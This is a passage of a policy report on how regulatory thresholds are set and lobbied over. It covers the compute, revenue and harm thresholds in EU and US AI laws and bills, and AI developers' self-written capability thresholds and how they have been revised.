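Agencies often settle the main points of a rule before they publish anything. Suppose an agency thinks a rule should cover banks above $50 billion but proposes $100 billion because it expects the banks to fight. The banks ask for $250 billion, and the agency keeps to $100 billion. A researcher who compares the proposal with the final rule will conclude that the banks failed, although their expected opposition had already doubled the threshold. Conversely, an agency that wants $100 billion may propose $50 billion to leave room for a concession, and the banks will then seem to have won a change that the agency had planned.

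Commenters may also have aims other than changing the rule. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe research in which organised interests submitted massive comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for a later lawsuit. If a court strikes down a rule because the agency ignored such a comment, researchers who look only at final rules will count the comment as a failure, even though the commenter succeeded in court.

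Studies of public comments can't detect influence on rules that skip the comment stage. *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025) reports that six science agencies skipped public comment for 182 of the roughly 600 final rules they issued in the first six months of the second Trump administration.

Even where comments exist, matching text is weak evidence that they influenced the rule. A firm and an agency may both have copied a phrase from a third document, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, or several commenters may have made the same point.

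Influence over regulatory boundaries is also hard to measure because a change of scope can take very few words. An eightyfold increase like the one in the swap-dealer threshold can require changing only a couple. In a rule of 30,000 words, Haeder and Yackee's software would record that as a change of less than 0.01 percent. Carpenter and colleagues' method would credit a commenter with about twenty words at most, and only if the comment had redrafted the sentence exactly as the agency did. A company that persuaded an agency to reword two pages of reporting instructions would score far higher.

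None of these studies reports changes of scope separately. Doing so would probably require people to read and code the rules by hand, as *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* did with a random sample of 182 rulemakings. It found that community groups and tribal governments were among the least likely to have their substantive demands met. A similar study could record who asked for each exemption or threshold, what the agency first proposed, and who got the number they wanted.

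## The compute, revenue and harm thresholds in AI law, and who shaped them

Lawmakers have used the amount of computation that went into training an AI model to decide whether it needs extra safety measures. Some have set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and others at 10^26, which is ten times higher. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. AI companies have lobbied over the boundaries of these laws since at least 2022. Most of the recorded disputes concern the wording around the threshold rather than the number itself, including disputes over whether a small copy of a large model counts and how much harm a model must threaten before a government can stop it.

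### Whom the laws cover

| Law or bill | Training compute above | Money test | Harm that counts as catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP, rebuttable | None | No figure |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the stricter duties | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| New York, RAISE Act (as amended in March 2026) | 10^26 | As in California | As in California |
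| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | As in California | As in California |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (federal bill, July 2026) | 10^26 | "Large": revenue above $50 million and $1 billion in spending. "Very large": $5 billion and $10 billion | 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes this as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission isn't persuaded,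 the duties apply, so the burden of proof is on the developer, as it was on drug makers after 1962.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on other evidence such as its number of users, and it can change the threshold without a new law. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's law sets one threshold for compute and another for revenue. A company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it must publish a plan for catastrophic risks, including capability thresholds that it defines itself. The state must reassess the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

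New York and Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes. Illinois also makes the large developers covered by its definitions get an audit by an independent third party, which no other American jurisdiction requires, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

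The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, keeps the states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations but changes the financial thresholds (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*). *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out tiers that combine revenue with spending on AI, and each tier carries the duties of those below it. PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, says the government would look at the previous 36 months.

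Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and spent 4 billion dollars on AI over three years, but has earned only 40 million. It would not face California's stricter duties. It would also stay out of the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier, because the bill requires a company to meet both a spending and a revenue threshold. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, proposed covering companies with either more than 500 million dollars of AI revenue or more than 1 billion a year in research spending, which would include this laboratory. Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford compliance but a poor one to the harm its model could do, which Kaplow's benchmark also requires.

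The harm thresholds in California's law and the FRONTIER Act also leave a gap, because the deaths or damage must come from a single incident. If criminals used a model for ten cyberattacks that each cost 200 million dollars, none would count as catastrophic, even though the total would be 2 billion dollars.

### A number above every model on the market

The 10^26 FLOP threshold comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to tell the government about the training and safety tests of any model above it. The Center for Data Innovation points out that no model on the market had exceeded the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, probably the strongest model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had adopted the number.

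The order did not explain its choice of threshold. Three months earlier, leading AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that applied only to models more powerful than those then on sale, including GPT-4. A threshold of five times GPT-4's training compute has much the same effect. Officials may have carried over a boundary that the companies had already accepted, though this is an inference from the timing. They also wanted warning of models that did not exist yet, which was a sensible reason to set the threshold above GPT-4.

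A threshold set above every product on sale exempts all of them, as the grandfather clause did for old chemicals. But AI companies replace their models every few months, and the new models can cross the threshold. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first to do so, in February 2025.

### What a compute threshold measures

Developers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

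Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words from which it learns. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is well above the European threshold and about a third of California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, closely matches this case, and Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. To reach 10^26 FLOP with the same number of parameters, a developer would need about 42 trillion tokens.

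Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek nevertheless reported results comparable with those of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models.

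Distillation opens a wider gap, because a developer can train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" and the student inherits much of the teacher's ability. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, far below either threshold, even if the teacher took a hundred times as much. Training compute also excludes the large amount of computing that reasoning models do when they answer a question.

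Training also gets more efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. A fixed compute threshold chosen to cover models with a particular ability will therefore soon miss new models that have it.

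Meanwhile, more and more models exceed the threshold because companies keep buying more computing power. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. It projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The same threshold can therefore become too strict for ordinary models and too lax for efficient ones. The fixed dollar thresholds for banks also become outdated, but far more slowly.

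The Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, wants a federal body to write a capability-based definition and update it regularly, in consultation with the private sector. This would deal with the drift, but officials would then depend on developers for many of the facts, and a disputed capability is harder to check than a count of operations.

A law can also set a threshold in money, but unlike a fixed compute threshold, a fixed cost threshold exempts larger training runs as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for 2 dollars an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP then costs about 14 million dollars, and one of 10^26 about 140 million. If a law covers runs above 10^26 FLOP only when they also cost more than 100 million dollars, the cost test exempts none of them at first. Once the price of computing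 halves, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about 70 million dollars, and the law covers only runs above about 1.4 × 10^26.

### Brussels: OpenAI, Mistral and the Code of Practice

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by use. It classed a program that ranked job applicants as "high-risk", for example, but not one that filtered spam. It left open how to treat a model that could do both. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the question. Billy Perrigo published it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), an article in TIME.

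OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers might use it in risky ways. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if people could mistake their text or images for human work, arguing that a separate duty to label such content was enough. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not class general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave "foundation models" their own, shorter list of duties, an approach OpenAI supported.

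Perrigo's documents show what OpenAI asked for, and the text changed in that direction, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the change. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar limits, and legislators had a good reason to hesitate, since a category defined by uses suits a general-purpose model poorly.

The Parliament still wanted binding duties for every foundation model. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations, the French, German and Italian governments objected. In a joint paper, they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", without penalties at first, and argued that the danger lay in how people apply AI. France had a national champion to protect in Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring. Its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister, campaigned publicly against strict rules. Germany had a similar company, Aleph Alpha.

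The three governments did not get self-regulation, because the December compromise made the duties binding. But it put the heavier duties only on models above 10^25 FLOP, while the Parliament's text had required every foundation model's developer to assess risks. This favored Mistral, whose models were then far below the threshold. The two-tier division did not originate with the three governments, since Spain, which chaired the talks among governments, had circulated a two-tier plan in October, before the joint paper. Their resistance may have helped to lighten the lower tier. Mistral soon crossed the threshold, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about twice 10^25 FLOP.

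The Act left the details to a Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from September 2024, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that developers had separate workshops with those experts, while most other participants could only submit written comments and attend large online meetings.

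The Code could not change the 10^25 threshold, but it could decide which risks developers above it had to assess. An early draft included large-scale discrimination, which the third draft, in March 2025, moved to a list of optional risks. The final version's required list covered only weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Both the unequal access and the change are well documented, and developers had wanted a shorter list. But the experts who wrote the Code did not work for the companies, and some safety researchers also preferred to concentrate on catastrophes.

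In 2025 the Commission also raised the compute threshold at which it treats a model as "general-purpose" and therefore subject to the Act's basic duties. The threshold was 10^22 FLOP in the draft guidelines of April and 10^23 in the final guidelines of July. The change followed a public consultation open to anyone, including developers, so the timing alone doesn't show who persuaded the Commission.

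### Sacramento: from SB 1047 to SB 53

When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and also any model that could be expected to perform about as well. The second clause would have covered efficient and distilled models. Critics objected that developers could not know in advance whether it applied to them. Wiener later replaced the clause with a cost test, so the bill covered a model only if its training had also cost more than $100 million.

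Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill only with amendments. It opposed a new state agency for frontier models, and it wanted companies to be answerable mainly for actual catastrophes instead of having to satisfy the state beforehand. In August Wiener dropped the agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. He said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. The record rarely includes the request, the change and the legislator's own attribution. These amendments changed duties and enforcement but did not move the boundary of what the bill regulated.

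OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by CCIA, a trade association that includes Google and Meta, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. But Newsom also argued in his veto message that the bill was too narrow, because focusing on the largest and most expensive models might lead the state to overlook smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

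That objection applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and its stricter duties apply only to companies with large revenues. The two bills differ much more in what they require. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophe and to be able to shut a model down, while SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose what they do. The boundary was probably not what stopped Newsom from signing SB 1047.

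Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025 using recommendations from experts Newsom had convened after the veto (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with the federal government. In September, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits and added the $500 million revenue test. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

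The record doesn't show who asked for the revenue test. The test helps smaller developers but not Google or OpenAI, whose revenues are far above the threshold. The harm threshold also rose, from $500 million in damage under SB 1047 to $1 billion under SB 53.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that month. It praised the exemptions for smaller companies and said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where modest bills that mirror industry practice have become law and the strictest ones have failed. Legislatures may copy existing practice because it is known to be workable. The resulting law still places little burden on the leading companies, because it mainly binds them to standards they had already chosen.

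### Albany rewrites the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, and to models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that the legislature rewrite it. New York governors often do this. As KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* explains, the governor negotiates changes with legislative leaders and signs the original bill, and the legislature then passes the changes in a separate bill. The amendment became law in March 2026. It replaced the cost test, the distillation clause and the ban on unreasonably risky releases with California's language.

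Without the cost test, the law will not cover fewer models as computing gets cheaper. But a distilled model now counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 FLOP, and few will. California had likewise dropped its clause on comparable performance, so neither state kept its original way of covering capable models below the compute threshold.

Industry hostility to the original act was public. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, announced in November 2025 that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the state assembly. Any claim that such pressure moved Hochul is an inference. She could also cite the convenience of a single standard. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* mentions concerns about a patchwork of rules for companies that operate nationwide,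 and Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, consider the convergence more important than the remaining differences. The aim of matching California adequately explains the new definitions, but uniformity alone didn't require New York to choose the weaker text.

MultiState reports that OpenAI has since endorsed the three states' approach as the basis of a de facto national standard, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism".

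### Anthropic's draft for Congress

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The 37-page draft does not name the company (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). But a spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the company's June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

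The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the states' figure, and includes a revenue test of 500 million dollars. The Commerce Department would be the regulator. It could have a model blocked only under narrow conditions:

- the risk is foreseeable and imminent;
- it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars in damage;
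- it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls;
- the department persuades a federal court, which can suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no other agency or official could suspend a model under the bill. Outside evaluators would examine the models every 180 days and tell Commerce within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

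Anthropic took the 50-casualty and 1 billion dollar figures from California's SB 53, where they define the risks that a developer must plan for and report. In the draft, they limit when the government can stop a model. A high threshold does little harm in a reporting rule, because a company can still choose to describe smaller dangers. In a blocking rule, it prevents the government from stopping a model that threatens only 40 lives.

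### Too weak, or too wide

Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill at once. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which sets standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Food companies that choose their own safety panels have a similar incentive.

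Critics also objected to the court procedure. Judges would decide every question without deference to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to weigh how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Congress gave supplement makers comparable protection in 1994. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell judges to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder to restrict a model than it is under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk.

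Commerce could not write standards for evaluators or for safe models either. If the draft became law, only Congress could tighten the rules, and the states could no longer fill the gap. That is a serious weakness because the compute needed for a given ability may fall tenfold in about two years. Hashim does praise the draft's provisions on security, on models that escape containment and on the risks of automated AI research.

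David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, made the opposite complaint, that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. His post is reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft partly supports his claim because it defines a frontier developer by compute alone, whereas in June Anthropic had proposed to regulate only developers that passed both the compute test and a money test. At the invented prices above, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about 14 million dollars, which many start-ups could raise. How much the bill would hurt them depends on which duties apply to developers below the 500 million dollar revenue threshold.

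Sacks and the safety advocates can both be right, because one complaint is about which companies the law covers and the other is about what the government can do to them. Anthropic would be covered under either compute threshold, so the lower one adds no burden for it but brings in smaller rivals, which is the danger Stigler worried about. The government's narrow blocking power also protects Anthropic. Both provisions serve the company's interests, but that doesn't establish its motive. The EU already uses the lower figure, 10^25, and falling training costs are a respectable reason to choose it.

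### The case for tying the government's hands

Anthropic had reason to fear that an agency able to halt a model on its own judgment could use that power to punish a critic or favour a competitor. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on the military use of its models. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that one federal court found a designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court upheld another made under a different law. The White House had also asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, apparently over cyber risks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

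Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. He compared the court procedure with those for urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that those hazards are ordinary, whereas some AI failures may be irreversible. He wanted the government to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He added that the government's only source of information inside the company would probably be an evaluator the developer had chosen.

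Anthropic offered a way to meet both concerns in its June framework. One option was a temporary order for cases of imminent catastrophe, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic also suggested that regulators rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient one. It opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft that reached Congress was weaker on evaluators, and its critics had good grounds to say that it didn't meet Anthropic's own condition for preemption.

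To explain part of the difference, Cimino wrote that the draft translated the framework for a few congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic wanted. He said these included ideas on slowing development from a recent essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, which were too new to turn into legal language. He added that some members of Congress would refuse any bill that did not restrain regulation. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill shows what it will settle for.

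By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the leak is clear evidence that the industry acted, but policy had not shifted because Congress had not adopted the text. In response to the criticism, Anthropic's Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption clause so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also wrote that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the harm thresholds, and that the bar for blocking a model should not be so high that the government could never use the power. On those two points he offered further discussion but no new wording.

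## Capability thresholds that AI developers write for themselves

The state AI laws use compute and revenue tests to determine which companies they cover, but developers themselves decide how dangerous a model must be before they have to act. Each publishes a safety framework with capability thresholds, which describe the capabilities that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A bank that models its own risk must still use a formula that regulators wrote, whereas an AI developer writes the threshold, measures its model against it and decides what happens next.

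### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

A developer names an ability it considers dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It chooses tests for that ability and decides what result would be alarming. Then it runs the tests, judges whether the model has reached the threshold and, if so, applies the safeguards it promised.

| Step | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Name the ability | Yes, the wording is public |
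| Choose the tests | Partly, because developers describe many tests but keep dangerous questions secret |
| Set the passing mark | Only if the developer publishes one |
| Run the tests | Partly, because outsiders can test a released model but seldom an internal one |
| Judge the result | Only with access to unpublished evidence |
| Apply the safeguards | Partly, because outsiders can attack a released model's filters but can't inspect the company's security |

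Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold depends heavily on judgment, as Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows. In one trial in the safety document published with the model, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 percent. Anthropic had to decide whether this difference amounted to significant help for an attacker. It concluded that it could not rule this out, and released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

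Anthropic stopped committing to tests in advance in October 2024, although a fixed passing mark would leave less room for judgment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires an argument about risk instead. The policy's list of past changes explains that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the most accurate tests change often. This is true in a field where models soon become too capable for existing tests, but without a published passing mark, outsiders can't tell when a model has failed.

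At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They need the board's approval only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides after advice from an internal safety group, and a board committee can overrule the decision.

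Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had contained a gap for eleven months, which the company had missed.

### Three thresholds for biological weapons

All three companies have a threshold for models that could help relatively unskilled people make biological weapons. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the wording in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the newest of four versions, but the wording below dates from 2025.

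| Framework | Whom the model would help | How much help counts | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People "with basic technical backgrounds" | It can "significantly help" them make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as those introduced with Claude Opus 4 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently before release |
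| Google DeepMind, 2025 wording | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Get internal approval of a safety argument before release |

None of these thresholds contains a number, so two careful assessors could disagree about the same test results. The assessment also depends on the baseline, which for OpenAI is the tools available in 2021. Suppose 10 novices in 100 could complete a dangerous task with those tools, 30 could do it with a rival's current model, and 35 could do it with OpenAI's new one. The new model adds 25 successes over the 2021 baseline but only five over the rival's model. A fixed baseline prevents a dangerous ability from seeming harmless because several companies now sell it. Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline, the AI models of 2023, for its separate threshold on novel weapons. That threshold covers a model that could replace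 one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

By August 2025 all three companies had a model at or near the novice threshold. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its coming models to reach the threshold, and in July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached it. In August Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off its early warning for biological and related weapons. Each company released its model with added safeguards, so the threshold has affected how companies release models but has not kept any off the market.

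### Revisions and the models near the line

Developers can rewrite their thresholds at any time, and they have done so often. These are some of the main changes:

| Date | Change | Reason given | Was a model near the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | The ability to copy itself and survive independently no longer triggers stricter safeguards; a threshold for AI research is added | The ability did not need those safeguards at the level first chosen | None reported |
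| April 2025, OpenAI | Persuasion removed | It does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm | Recent models were one level below the line that barred release |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users is the larger danger | Yes, Claude Opus 4 |
| September 2025, Google | Harmful manipulation added | Misuse could change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | None reported |
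| February 2026, Anthropic | Promise to pause without adequate safeguards replaced | A pause by one company might not make the world safer | Yes, Claude Opus 4.6 |

The May 2025 change looks the most convenient for Anthropic. It took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 under the newly narrowed security standard. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable for biological weapons, since a working way around the filters could spread to thousands of users. But the company may also have been unable to protect the model against its own skilled staff in time, and the published record doesn't show which reason mattered more.

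OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion when it limited its tracking to dangers that met five criteria, which The Decoder lists as plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Critics thought persuasion met these criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz conceded that much of the response must come from society but thought OpenAI should still track persuasion. Google added a similar threshold five months later, which also suggests that whether to track persuasion was an open question.

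Anthropic has sometimes relaxed a rule in its own policy after breaking it. A review of the policy's first year found that the company had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests could not establish the safety margin it had promised. The new policy allowed six months between rounds and dropped the exact margin (Anthropic 2026). The company disclosed these lapses itself and said that rushed tests were worse tests, which may well be right. But a regulated firm would normally have to persuade its regulator before doubling a deadline.

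Some revisions have made the frameworks stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. That month Google DeepMind (2025) updated its description of its framework to announce "tracked capability levels" in certain areas, in addition to its existing critical levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on the Frontier Risk blog, calls the update an improvement overall but adds that Google still relies on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

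### If a rival goes first

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also allows it to "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI set itself four conditions for doing so. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

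Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its first policy had committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it promises to follow the stricter recommendations only in some circumstances. For its most capable models, Anthropic will delay as needed if either:

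- it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it;
- it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for the safety of its own models, and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs.

It may pause in other circumstances too, and says it would strongly consider doing so, but it has not promised to.

A serious argument for this is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to improve safety. But suppose three companies have adopted Anthropic's policy, and their models are equally capable and lack adequate safeguards. None is clearly ahead, and none can show that all its rivals are safe, so neither of Anthropic's conditions would require a pause. Each could continue because of the other two, even if all three would prefer to stop together. Each would also judge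 its rivals' safety from the outside, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to do so.

Anthropic says third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Until they can, the main limit on OpenAI's adjustment clause is the company's promise to announce any adjustment publicly.

### The research threshold Anthropic says it has met

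Anthropic has found its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research the hardest to apply. Such a model could bring forward every other danger, because all capabilities would improve faster. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of progress doubles, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

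Suppose that in a normal year companies use 3 times as much computing power as the year before and use it 3 times as efficiently, for a combined gain of 9 times. At twice that pace, they would make two normal years' progress in one year, a gain of 81 times.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the previous version of this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the risk report on that model did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

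Anthropic replaced the threshold in its rewrite two weeks later, and has since clarified or revised the new one twice. In April it specified that a doubling meant faster overall progress, not more productive researchers. In July it added that a steady overall pace would not count, however much of the work AI was doing. If AI doubled what researchers achieved, but a decline in other sources of progress halved the overall pace, the two effects would cancel out and the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasoned that steady progress gives little reason to expect runaway acceleration. The July change fits the threshold's purpose but also makes it harder to reach.

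The July revision took effect a week before Anthropic assessed its models for its August risk report. The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version included the statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. In the example above, that would be a gain of about 76 instead of 81. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

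On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face heavy liability, which may have encouraged candour there. But Anthropic deserves credit for not waiting until acceleration had shown up in test results, since by then the research the threshold is meant to govern would be over.

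Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and outside review of its risk reports. The company describes some of these as goals it will grade publicly rather than hard commitments.

### How the law adopts the companies' thresholds

California's SB 53 leaves large frontier developers to define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk and sets no minimum. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a company fails to publish a framework, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its risks.

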